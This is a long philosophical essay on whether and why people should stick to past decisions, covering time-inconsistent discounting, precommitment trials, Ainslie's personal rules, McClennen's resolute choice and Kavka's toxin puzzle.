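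Cohen and Handfield's account gives the verdicts most people would want, but it depends on what benefits a typical person. They accept that someone in unusual circumstances might benefit from constantly changing her mind, and they would still call her irresolute. She could fairly ask why a habit that suits most people should set the standard for her. They answer that agency requires the habit. But an agent can need some resolve without needing it on a given occasion, just as Korsgaard's agent can need principles without needing to keep a given one.

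### Does the past matter at all?

Brian Hedden denies that a past decision is in itself a reason to act on it. On his view, known as time-slice rationality, whether someone is rational at a moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. What she thought on Sunday can affect whether she is rational on Tuesday only through what she remembers, believes or wants on Tuesday.

Hedden can still explain why people should often stick to their decisions. Liberman quotes Hedden's suggestion that the stability of intentions is a causal fact. If a person has evidence that she usually forms sensible intentions and that temptation often leads her to reconsider them, it is rational for her not to reconsider unless she has strong evidence that this case is different. The man with the drug may therefore rely on his memory of having decided, as he would on a note from a sensible friend.

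The best reply draws on Cohen and Handfield, who wrote before Hedden's book appeared. The underground man might have a perfectly coherent state of mind at every moment and still fail as an agent, because none of his conclusions last long enough to guide what he does. If that is a failure of rationality, then being rational depends partly on how a person's states of mind connect over time. Hedden could answer that the man, like someone with a poor memory, lacks a useful causal tendency and is unlucky rather than irrational.

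False memories help to test whether a past decision is itself a reason to act. Suppose the runner wakes on Tuesday clearly remembering that she decided on Sunday to run, but she only dreamed it. If she had dreamed that she promised a friend, she would owe the friend nothing, however vivid the dream. But getting up because of a dreamed decision seems just as rational as getting up because of a real one, so long as she can't tell them apart. If she finds out, she loses her evidence that she once thought the matter through. It is not obvious that she loses anything else, so anyone who thinks the past decision has authority of its own has to identify some further loss.

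## Precommitment and personal rules

A runner who doubts that Sunday's decision to run on Tuesday will influence her when Tuesday comes can give herself another reason to run. She can arrange to meet a friend at ten past six, or give her sister fifty dollars to keep if she stays in bed. Economists' interest in such arrangements goes back to Strotz (1955), who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* when a person who makes the best available plan will carry it out.

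### Why people abandon their best plans

Strotz imagines a consumer who has to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. The consumer is certain about the future, can revise his plan whenever he likes, and gives less weight to satisfactions that are further away. He may look forward to champagne on 26 September simply because that is his birthday, in which case the weight he gives it stays the same as the date approaches. But if he discounts the champagne because it is months away, its weight grows as the months pass, and his ranking of two future dates can change.

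Strotz proves that a person who discounts future satisfactions by their distance in time will confirm his original plan at every later date only if he discounts at a constant rate. A constant rate gives a satisfaction t years away the weight kᵗ for some fixed k, so the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same to him in 1957 as it was in 1956. If he discounts in any other way, he will generally depart from his plan even if everything turns out as he expected.

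Suppose a woman values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. She can have $40 on a certain day or $100 three days after that. Five days before the smaller reward is due, she values the $40 at 40/6, or about 6.7, and the $100 at 100/9, or about 11.1. One day before, she values both at 20. When she can have the $40 immediately, she values it at 40 and the $100 at 25. So she prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is a day away, and after that she prefers the smaller one. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie writes that impulsiveness is usually defined this way, as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, without any new information about its value.

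Strotz thinks it is irrational to follow a plan merely because it was best at an earlier date, so she should not wait for the $100 just because she planned to. He therefore rejects binding by reason, but he thinks a rational person will foresee the conflict and prepare for it. She can limit herself to plans she will actually follow, which is sophisticated choice under another name. Or she can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty. He calls someone who does neither a "spendthrift", who typically resolves to start saving next month or says that "the next one is the last one".

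It is less clear whose preferences the preparations should serve. Strotz compares a person over time to "an infinity of individuals", and asks what to think of an irrevocable trust if the man who set it up later tries to revoke it. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) doubts that any common standard exists for ranking naive, precommitted and sophisticated behaviour. It cites a model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which foresight does harm, because a sophisticated person takes an immediate reward too early and does worse in the long run than a naive one.

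### Ulysses and other captains

Strotz takes his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. He needs this instruction as much as the ropes, because he is the captain and could otherwise order them to free him. He avoids Hobbes's objection by leaving his release to the crew, who will ignore his pleas.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made its title story the standard model of self-binding. By Elster's definition, people bind themselves only if they set off some causal process in the outside world, so merely making a resolution does not count. The economist Thomas Schelling collected more ordinary devices, such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room. He also described a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients could deposit a letter confessing their addiction. A doctor, for example,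 might address the letter to the board that could take away his licence. The clinic would post the letter if a laboratory test showed that the patient had used cocaine.

The ropes work by prevention and the letter by incentive, since the doctor can still take cocaine but would probably lose his career. Many household devices that look like prevention are mild incentives. Someone who keeps no chocolate in the house can still walk to the shop, and someone whose alarm clock is across the room can turn it off and go back to bed.

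Bratman denies that Ulysses governs himself at the mast, since the ropes determine where he goes, whatever he thinks. The doctor can weigh his licence against the drug and decide to abstain, so by Bratman's standard he may well be governing himself at that moment. But he does so in the same way as anyone who obeys a speed limit to avoid a fine.

Strotz argues that people don't precommit more often, despite its usefulness, because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will make sacrifices to keep their options open. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast to resist the Sirens, but this would also have stopped him from escaping a fire.

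### Trials with savers and smokers

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a savings account with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. Each customer chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw money until she reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so people who trusted themselves to save had little reason to open it, although some may have wanted to keep relatives from getting the money.

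The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients after randomly assigning them to three groups. They offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one. A second group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a control group received no visit. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to about 81 per cent of what clients had held before. The average gain over the encouragement group was smaller and could have been due to chance. Half the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

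The bank would let a customer out early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but it required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document, whereas the man who resolved not to use his phone after nine would have been the only judge of what counted as an emergency. In the first six months, no customer asked for an early release. Customers rolled over 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year, though they could have taken the money, which suggests that most of them did not regret having tied it up.

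*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract for smokers at the same bank. A smoker who signed deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed. Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Smokers offered the contract, whether or not they signed, were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months.

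The researchers also gave surprise tests at twelve months and estimated that the offer raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, compared with a control-group rate of roughly 9 to 15 per cent. The bank had already returned or donated all the deposits by then, so the contract's penalty cannot explain why people were still abstaining. Giné and colleagues suggest that temporary commitments can help people form good habits, in which case binding by incentive had become binding by construction.

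But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit. Later evidence suggests that many people choose the wrong contract. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. Everyone received a savings plan and an ordinary account, and half could also commit to regular deposits, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. Twenty-seven per cent of those offered this contract accepted it. The offer raised average savings by 585 pesos compared with the control group, but 55 per cent of those who signed defaulted and paid penalties of about a day's wages.

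Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of these defaults. If illness or lost work had caused them, people would have dropped out at various points, but almost everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Eighty per cent had chosen the lowest penalty the bank allowed. John concludes that many customers knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who understood themselves better were less likely to sign and, if they did, less likely to default.

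Some of those who failed to quit may still have benefited. Giné and colleagues heard from clients who had spent less on cigarettes without quitting. But a person who designs her own penalty has to predict how strongly she will be tempted, and if she underestimates this, she can end up lapsing and paying the fine too.

### Treating today's choice as a precedent

Ainslie thinks people can also change their incentives without outside enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, he argues that a person comes to see each choice as a test case for similar choices later. If she gives in today, she has reason to expect that she will give in next time. On this account, a personal rule groups choices together so that the expected benefits of all of them depend on the present one.

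Suppose the woman choosing between $40 and $100 faces the same choice every four days. She believes that whatever she does today, she will also do on the next five occasions. She is therefore comparing two series of rewards, which she values today as follows:

| Occasion | Always takes the smaller reward | Always waits |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| In 4 days | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| In 8 days | 4.4 | 8.3 |
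| In 12 days | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| In 16 days | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| In 20 days | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Total | 59.8 | 61.3 |

The $40 available today still looks better to her than the later $100. But she already prefers the larger reward on each later occasion, and her preferences on five later occasions together outweigh today's temptation. If she counts only five occasions including today, the totals are 57.9 for taking the smaller reward and 57.1 for waiting, so she gives in.

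This works only because her discount rate is not constant. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* notes that hyperbolic discounting, the kind in the example, predicts the effect, but exponential discounting, which has Strotz's constant rate, does not. With a constant rate, each later pair of rewards is a scaled-down copy of today's pair, so if she prefers the smaller reward today, she will prefer it in any bundle.

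### Experiments on bundling

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, tested this arithmetic on 252 adults online. Each participant chose between a total of $500 starting immediately and a total of $1,000 starting later. The money came in one, three or nine instalments, and a single choice determined all of them. People were willing to wait longer when there were more instalments. The researchers kept the totals the same, which ruled out the explanation that people are more patient about larger sums.

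The money was hypothetical, though, and participants could not change their minds between instalments, whereas someone following a personal rule can. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people value a series of rewards differently from a single reward, but it does not show that they can stick to a choice about a whole series.

Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, came closer to testing this. Thirty smokers and thirty non-smokers at the University of Cape Town chose four times, at two-week intervals, between a smaller sum of real money sooner and a larger sum later. One group chose freely each time. In a second group, each person's first choice determined the other three. The researchers told a third group that people often keep making the same choice they made at first, but left them free to choose differently each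 time.

Smokers became more patient both when the first choice was binding and when they only heard the suggestion. Non-smokers did not change in either case, perhaps because they already thought of such choices as a series. The smokers who only heard the suggestion provide the best evidence here for Ainslie's account, because they kept all their original options. But the study divided only thirty smokers among three conditions, so it needs repeating. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting.

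*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* explains that the full theory is hard to test because a person's current preferences and her expectations about her later choices affect each other. An experimenter can fix the later choices, but then the participant no longer has to predict them.

### Just this once

Suppose the woman's next choice falls on her birthday. She reasons that taking the $40 today will tell her nothing about ordinary days, so she can take it and still wait on the next five occasions. Using the same figures, her prospects are:

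| | Waits on the next five occasions | Takes the smaller reward on the next five |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| Takes the $40 today | 76.3 | 59.8 |

She gains 15 by taking the money now, whatever she does later, yet she would rather wait every time than give in every time. Her choices have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Ainslie compares a person's successive choices to a repeated version of this game.

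She will wait today only if she thinks that waiting makes her much more likely to wait later. If we assume for simplicity that she will make the same choice on all five later occasions, she has to believe that waiting today raises her chance of waiting on them by at least 91 percentage points. With eleven later occasions, about 58 points are enough, so she can keep to a rule that covers more occasions even if she is less sure that today's choice affects the later ones.

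The birthday excuse works by separating today's choice from her choices on other days. A birthday comes only once a year, but a wet morning, a bad day at work and the end of a holiday are special too. If she knows she can nearly always find something special about the day, accepting one excuse is good evidence that she will accept others. Asking what will happen if she accepts excuses of this kind can help her keep the rule on her birthday. A rule against all cigarettes also leaves less to argue about than a rule that allows them on special occasions.

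Some people, however, make only one exception a year. Ainslie's account gives them no reason to forgo it. Korsgaard would still call it acting against one's own principle, but for Ainslie the exception is a mistake only if it leaves them worse off later.

If giving in today would damage an agent's confidence and so make her more likely to give in next time, she has an ordinary incentive to wait, because today's choice affects her later rewards. But today's choice may only be evidence of how impulsive she already is. Waiting would then not make her any less impulsive, and it is much less obvious that she has a reason to avoid giving in just because it would be bad news.

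Where the effect on her confidence is real, it is a partial answer to Hobbes. The runner can cancel her rule when it rains, but she will still have seen herself drop it for that reason, which may make her next rule harder to believe in. Unlike Holton's runner, who protects her resolution by not reopening the question, she can think about this as much as she likes.

None of this requires her earlier decision to have authority of its own. A woman who had never adopted a rule, but had noticed that she tends to repeat whatever she did last time, would have the same incentive to wait. Adopting a rule can strengthen that incentive by making a lapse stronger evidence that she will lapse again, but the rule still binds her through the incentive.

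The incentive also disappears if the series has a known end. If the woman knows that there will be only six occasions, the totals favour waiting today. But four days from now only five will remain, and the totals will favour the $40. If she foresees this, she has no grounds for expecting to wait later, so she cannot bundle the choices even today. Ainslie's account therefore requires a series with no foreseeable end. On a last occasion, she has no later choice to protect, so the account gives her no reason to wait. If she ought to wait even then because she decided to, a different account is needed to explain why.

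## McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen thinks that a person can rationally carry out a plan because it was the best one when she adopted it, even on a last occasion with no later choices to protect. This is why his resolute chooser watches one episode and stops. He first developed the idea to address a problem other than temptation. In *Connections* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he describes his target as the inconsistency facing agents whose way of evaluating risk does not fit expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

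### A gamble that looks better from a distance

An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock a woman will draw one. If it is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses at 9.05 between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Lotito takes this example from Howard Raiffa, who used it to turn a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais into a choice over time.

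```
( )--- white (0.11) ---> [ ]--- gamble ----> $5m (10/11) or $0 (1/11)
 |                        |
 |                        +---- sure sum --> $1m
 |
 +---- orange (0.89) ---> $0
```

At 8.55 she considers what to do if she draws a white ball. Planning to gamble gives her a 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 chance of $5 million, while planning to take the sure sum gives her a 0.11 chance of $1 million. She prefers the gamble, which lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point but pays five times as much. At 9.05, holding a white ball, she prefers the sure million. Most experimental subjects show a similar pattern when they face Allais's original pair of choices.

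No assignment of utilities fits both of her preferences. If she prefers the sure sum at 9.05, then

u($1m) > 10/11 u($5m) + 1/11 u($0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.11 and adding 0.89 u($0) gives

0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0).

The second line means that planning to take the sure sum has the higher expected utility at 8.55, but she preferred planning to gamble. She therefore violates the independence axiom. For any prospects A, B and Q and any probability p above zero, the axiom requires that

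A ≻ B if and only if [A, p; Q, 1−p] ≻ [B, p; Q, 1−p],

where "≻" means "is preferred to". Here A is the sure million, B is the gamble, Q is nothing and p is 0.11.

### Four conditions that conflict

McClennen states four conditions on choice over time: dynamic consistency, separability, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, and simple reduction. Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence requires an agent to evaluate a plan the same way whether or not she has a button that would carry it out for her. Simple reduction applies when she has only one choice to make, at the start, and requires her to rank her plans exactly as she ranks the chances of outcomes they give her.

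The woman at the urn cannot satisfy all four:

1. If someone simply offered her the million or the gamble, she would take the million.
2. By separability, she takes the million at 9.05.
3. By dynamic consistency, the plan she accepts at 8.55 is the plan to take the million.
4. By coincidence, she would also choose that plan if she could press a button at 8.55 to carry it out.
5. By simple reduction, she must rank an 11 per cent chance of $1 million above a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and she doesn't.

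The economist Peter Hammond had used a similar argument to defend expected utility theory. He derived the independence axiom from the principle that people should value acts only by their consequences. McClennen splits this principle into separate conditions to ask which of them a rational person could do without. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, also argues that someone who violates independence can still be dynamically consistent once we drop other, often hidden, assumptions.

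A naive chooser plans at 8.55 to gamble but takes the million at 9.05, which breaks dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and settles for an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, although she would have pressed a button for the gamble, so she gives up coincidence. A resolute chooser plans to gamble and does so, even though she has a one in eleven chance of getting nothing after turning down a certain $1 million. She gives up separability, because she would have taken the million if she had faced the same choice without the urn beforehand.

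### Paying for help

Suppose someone offers at 8.55 to make the woman's 9.05 choice for her, for a fee of $1,000 payable whatever happens. If she is sophisticated, she will probably accept, since a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is still attractive after the fee. To compare the results, assume that the gamble fails on one particular ball of the eleven white ones.

| Ball drawn | Pays for help and gambles | Gambles unaided |
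|---|---|---|
| Orange (89 balls) | −$1,000 | $0 |
| White, gamble succeeds (10 balls) | $4,999,000 | $5,000,000 |
| White, gamble fails (1 ball) | −$1,000 | $0 |

She is $1,000 worse off whichever ball she draws. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen says that such a person could do better "regardless of the turn of events" by acting as her own agent. The comparison requires only that she prefer more money to less. It doesn't depend on how she feels about risk, or on whether her 8.55 ranking is wiser than her 9.05 ranking.

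A naive chooser can lose money too. Suppose she will receive the sure sum by default if she draws a white ball. She pays $1,000 at 8.55 to switch to the gamble. If the ball is white, she pays another $1,000 at 9.05 to switch back, and ends up with $998,000 instead of $1 million. If the ball is orange, she has spent $1,000 for nothing. McClennen argues in *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* (1990) that violating independence need not lead to losses like this, although naive choosers who violate it can typically be made to lose money.

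McClennen's argument for resoluteness is pragmatic. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen accepts a condition as a requirement of rationality only if people who violate it pursue their own aims less effectively. Resolute choosers violate separability but pay no unnecessary fees, so he concludes that separability is not a requirement of rationality.

The argument is narrower than it looks. If nobody offers her a way to bind herself, the sophisticated chooser takes the million when she draws a white ball. She then does better than the resolute chooser on the one ball where the gamble fails, because she has $1 million and the resolute chooser has nothing. McClennen therefore has to rely on the 8.55 ranking to say that the resolute chooser does better by her own preferences. A woman who satisfied the independence axiom would have no conflict to resolve. The argument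 is strongest for someone who has Allais's preferences, intends to keep them, and would otherwise pay to bind herself.

### Is separability part of rationality?

Many decision theorists would call a woman irrational if she prefers a million dollars but turns it down because of 89 balls she didn't draw, no matter how many fees she saves.

Whether it is rational to stick to a plan matters because philosophers often defend the axioms of expected utility with money-pump arguments, which show that people who violate the axioms can be led into a sure loss. If sticking to a plan is rational, a sure loss may show only that the loser failed to stick to one. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) lists this among the influential objections to such arguments and tries to rebut it. Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticises Hammond's argument but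 offers a related one, modelled on the Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. So one can reject Hammond's defence of expected utility without accepting McClennen's alternative.

In *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, Fumagalli (2021) defends rational choice theory against the charge that people who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than they could. He contrasts localists, who think a rational person maximises only the payoffs still to come at a given point, with globalists such as McClennen, who consider the payoffs from the whole decision problem. He asks localists to imagine a billionaire who will pay someone a million dollars tomorrow if she intends today to hand back one dollar after the money arrives. By then, handing it back will gain her nothing, so a localist has to say that she cannot rationally intend to do it. Fumagalli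 finds this absurd, but he also rejects the globalist view that she can always rationally form such an intention. In his view, that depends on how much control she has over her intentions.

The example shows that the intention would be worth having, but it less clearly shows that handing back the dollar is rational. A localist can call handing it back a tiny mistake that the agent does well to be disposed to make, just as Parfit's victim does well to take a drug that makes him irrational.

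In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek attacks the pragmatic argument more directly. He denies that success is either necessary or sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational, and he builds on David Velleman's comparison with belief: a careful method of inquiry sometimes leads to a false belief, and a lucky guess can be true without being rational. Similarly, resolute people might do well without resoluteness being rational.

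David Gauthier thinks that action and belief differ here. Someone in Stalin's Russia might live better by believing whatever the party claimed, and she might recognise this while knowing that the evidence was against it. But nobody can recognise that an act will make her life go better and still reject it as irrational for failing to aim at success. Verbeek replies that the success of an act corresponds to the truth of a belief, not to its usefulness, and that nobody can recognise that a belief is true and still reject it for the sake of good method. He concedes that a rational planner needs a justified belief that her way of choosing will succeed.

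Verbeek also doubts that "better by her own lights" always has a clear meaning. In one of his examples, a person wants to minimize her largest possible regret. Her regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got by choosing differently. She can choose lottery B now, or give it up and choose between A and C later. She has no idea which of three events will occur.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret among A, B and C | Largest regret between A and C |
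|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

She prefers A when all three are available, but prefers C once B is no longer available. In pairs, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so her preferences alone don't determine a best outcome. Verbeek thinks she should plan on A and keep to it, because regret concerns everything she could have had, including B. But he recommends sophisticated choice to a potential addict who knows his will is weak, and naive choice to the boy who expects to stop finding girls repulsive. All three people's preferences shift in the same way. If Verbeek is right, resoluteness is sometimes rational, but whether it is depends on why the person has those preferences.

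### What the later self gains

McClennen also considers the objection that resolute choice isn't feasible. His critics say people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out against their later preferences, so anyone who tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser. If the woman at the urn cannot gamble unaided, the $1,000 buys her something she couldn't get for free, so it isn't wasted.

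An addict may well be unable to keep to his plan, but the woman at the urn only has to say "gamble". Verbeek points out that a plan like hers seems unavailable only if we assume she will choose as separability requires, which is the point in dispute. Still, being able to say "gamble" doesn't give her a motive to say it.

To explain what motivates people to be resolute, McClennen treats a person as a series of selves, each with its own preferences. He thinks people can plausibly be resolute when both the earlier and the later self do better than they would under sophisticated choice. He calls this intrapersonal optimality. The idea appears in the 1990 book, and he later gave it a larger role in explaining how people resist temptation. Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, describes the resulting plan as one a person can defend both when she makes it and when she acts on it, partly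 because planning saves resources she values at both times.

The television viewer meets this condition. If she were sophisticated she would watch nothing, and before and after the first episode she prefers one episode to none. Whether the woman at the urn meets it depends on what she would have done otherwise:

| Alternative to gambling unaided | Does the 8.55 self gain? | Does the 9.05 self gain? |
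|---|---|---|
| Paying $1,000 to lock in the gamble | yes | yes |
| Taking the million if the ball is white | yes | no |

So the later version of the argument does not support resoluteness in the basic Allais case, where nobody is selling help. The argument can also fail to select a plan. Lotito studies two players who move in turn and finds games with two outcomes that both players prefer to the outcome of sophisticated choice. He suggests they would need to bargain over which to aim for.

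Even when both selves gain, they gain relative to something that didn't happen. At 9.05 the woman has already saved the $1,000, and she will keep it whatever she chooses. Gauthier's test for keeping commitments uses a similar comparison and faces the same difficulty. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez argues that resolute choice seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it can guide action. An observer can see that resolute people avoid fees, but at 9.05 the woman sees a million dollars and a gamble she likes less.

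### Bargaining with oneself

One defense of her choice is that her earlier and later selves have an agreement. Bratman objected that the earlier self is no longer there to do her part. Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, does not find this decisive, since people can have reason to keep an assurance they gave to someone who has died. But she argues that the comparison with cooperation fails anyway.

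If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. Thoma compares her to a farmer who takes a break from harvesting his field and returns to find that a neighbour has finished it, uninvited, in the hope of getting help later. Returning the favour might be nice, but the farmer's own aims don't require it. If the selves are the same agent, she has changed her mind. That is like the neighbour coming to dislike the farmer and preferring to work alone, in which case it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping him. The bargain works only if the later self is close enough to the earlier one for the resolution to be hers, yet distinct enough that her new preferences don't replace the old ones, and Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

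Someone might answer that the viewer still wanted to get back to work all along, and that her preference for a second episode misrepresents what she wants. Thoma finds this plausible, but then the viewer should stop because stopping serves her real desires, and she needs no agreement with herself. Thoma allows one exception, for cases where a person's underlying desires permit several rankings equally well. Sticking to one ranking could then help her avoid an outcome that is worse on all of them, such as watching nothing.

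This criticism fits the viewer better than the woman at the urn, who wants as much money as possible throughout. At 9.05 she may still think that a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If so, she has not changed her mind about the two plans, so it is less obvious that there are two parties with different aims.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, is more hopeful about cooperation. Successive selves share some interests, he argues, and cannot hide their intentions from each other. He wants them to avoid dominated plans, meaning plans that some other feasible plan matches or beats whatever happens, and beats in at least one case. As a minimum, each self could refuse any step that belongs to no undominated plan. This would prevent money pumps, but Jaffray shows that steps from different undominated plans can still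 combine into a dominated one. He therefore proposes a compromise:

1. Generate a number of undominated plans, by assigning different sets of probabilities to the events and finding the plan with the highest expected gain for each set.
2. Starting from the last choices, let each self accept any continuation that it values at no more than a fixed amount below the best one it knows it can enforce.
3. Discard every plan that contains a continuation some self rejects.
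4. Let each self in turn, moving back towards the start, choose the best of what remains by its own ranking.

Suppose that at 9.05 the woman values the million at 100 and the gamble at 90. If the fixed amount is 15, her later self accepts the gamble, and her earlier self gets the plan she wanted. If it is 5, her later self refuses the gamble, so she plans to take the million. She doesn't pay for help in either case, because the procedure eliminates that plan at the first step. In more complicated trees, the later selves may reject every plan on the list, and then the procedure fails.

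The compromise is more realistic than making every later self obey the first one. But Jaffray assumes that the selves are willing to give something up. The procedure doesn't give a self that will sacrifice at most 15 any reason to sacrifice that much.

### Whether she still prefers the million

Perhaps the woman sacrifices nothing. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the plan one has chosen. On this description, she has come to prefer the gamble by 9.05 and takes it because she prefers it. Some critics go further and say that a rational person always ranks highest, at the time of acting, whatever she intentionally does. Fumagalli, discussing Kavka's toxin, replies that this objection presupposes the localist view. A person may expect an act to bring her less from that point on and still do it because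 she takes her intention to be a sufficient reason. He is right that the critics need an argument for this claim, but some people's preferences surely adjust.

Rabinowicz combines such adjustment with foresight in what he calls wise choice, which rejects separability. At 8.55 a wise chooser asks what she would prefer at 9.05 if she had planned to gamble. She can plan to gamble if she would then prefer the gamble, but has to look for another plan if she would still prefer the million. This deals with the problem of motive only for people whose preferences follow their plans, and gives no reason to gamble to a woman who planned to but now wants the million.

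McClennen's account is ambiguous on this point. He sometimes seems to treat resoluteness as an ability to commit oneself and act accordingly, and at other times as a sensitivity to context, so that the chances a person has already faced still affect how she ranks her remaining options. The economist Mark Machina developed a model of the second kind. In it, as Lotito explains, a risk that a person has already run is used up but still bears on her later choices. At 9.05 Machina's agent still counts the 89 orange balls, compares a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and gambles without any effort of will.

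Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent, and in the urn case they lead to the same choice. Their implications differ if the woman never made a plan. Suppose a friend entered her in the draw and drew for her, and she first hears of the draw at 9.05, when she learns the ball was white. If resoluteness is an ability to keep commitments, she has none to keep and may take the million. If it is sensitivity to context, the orange balls count just as they would have if she had known about them, and she should gamble.

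Fumagalli describes a later proposal by Rabinowicz, unified choice, that helps separate context from commitment. A unified chooser acts at each moment on her current evaluation of the whole decision tree. If the woman at the urn still ranks the two original prospects as she did at 8.55, she gambles. The television viewer currently ranks watching two episodes first, so she watches another. A person can therefore give up separability without treating her past preferences as authoritative, and the viewer needs more than context to stop.

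McClennen did not always require an actual resolution. According to Piper, he accepts that a person may consider what she would have resolved earlier if she had thought about it. Piper welcomes this and, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, treats resoluteness as an exercise of reason rather than will, in which the agent ranks alternatives consistently over time. On this view, the woman whose friend entered her in the draw should gamble, because she would have planned to. Updateless decision theories also judge an agent's acts by a policy that would have been best in advance, whether or not the agent adopted it.

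This would answer Hobbes's objection that an agent can repeal her own decisions, since she can't repeal a fact about what she would have decided. But it would also make the actual decision unnecessary. If the runner ought to get up on Tuesday because that is what she would have chosen on Sunday, she ought to get up even if she made no decision on Sunday.

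## The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's rational commitments

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars tomorrow morning, but only if he actually intends at midnight tonight to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. He doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and after the money arrives he is free to change his mind.

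At first he thinks he will form the intention to drink, take the money and leave the toxin alone. But if that is his plan at midnight, he doesn't intend to drink. Since a million dollars is worth a day's illness to him, he then considers actually drinking the toxin. But by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. He will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and he already knows this at midnight.

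His son suggests some precommitments. The man could promise someone who would never release him that he will drink, or sign a contract giving everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he doesn't. He could also hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink. The billionaire's terms forbid all such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. The man can therefore win only if his decision itself gives him a reason to drink, or if he can intend to do something he has no reason to do.

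Kavka doubts that people can intend to do what they have no reason to do. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. If it were a command that people gave themselves, the man could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives him a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe, however much they would gain by believing something else.

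Policies can raise the same difficulty. A shopkeeper might want a policy of prosecuting every thief because having it would deter theft, even though each prosecution would cost him more than it gained. Kavka's argument implies that he can't sincerely adopt the policy if he knows he will have no reason to prosecute when the time comes.

### Ted, and people who never release themselves

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) describes a man, Ted, who wins the money. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks every non-lethal toxin that comes near him, by disguising it or by making him sleepwalk, unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. Ted therefore knows that he will drink the billionaire's toxin whatever he decides. He has no reason to drink it, but he can choose whether to drink it intentionally, and the million dollars is a reason to choose to do so. After the money arrives,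 he has no reason to drop the intention, because he would end up drinking the toxin anyway.

Mele concludes that most people can't intend to drink the toxin because they are convinced that they won't even try, and nobody can intend to do something while convinced that they won't try to do it. If he is right, Kavka goes too far in saying that every intention rests on a reason for the act. But ordinary people believe they won't drink because they see that they will have no reason to, so they still don't win the prize. Ted wins it only because he can't avoid the toxin, which makes him a poor model for someone with a policy she is free to break.

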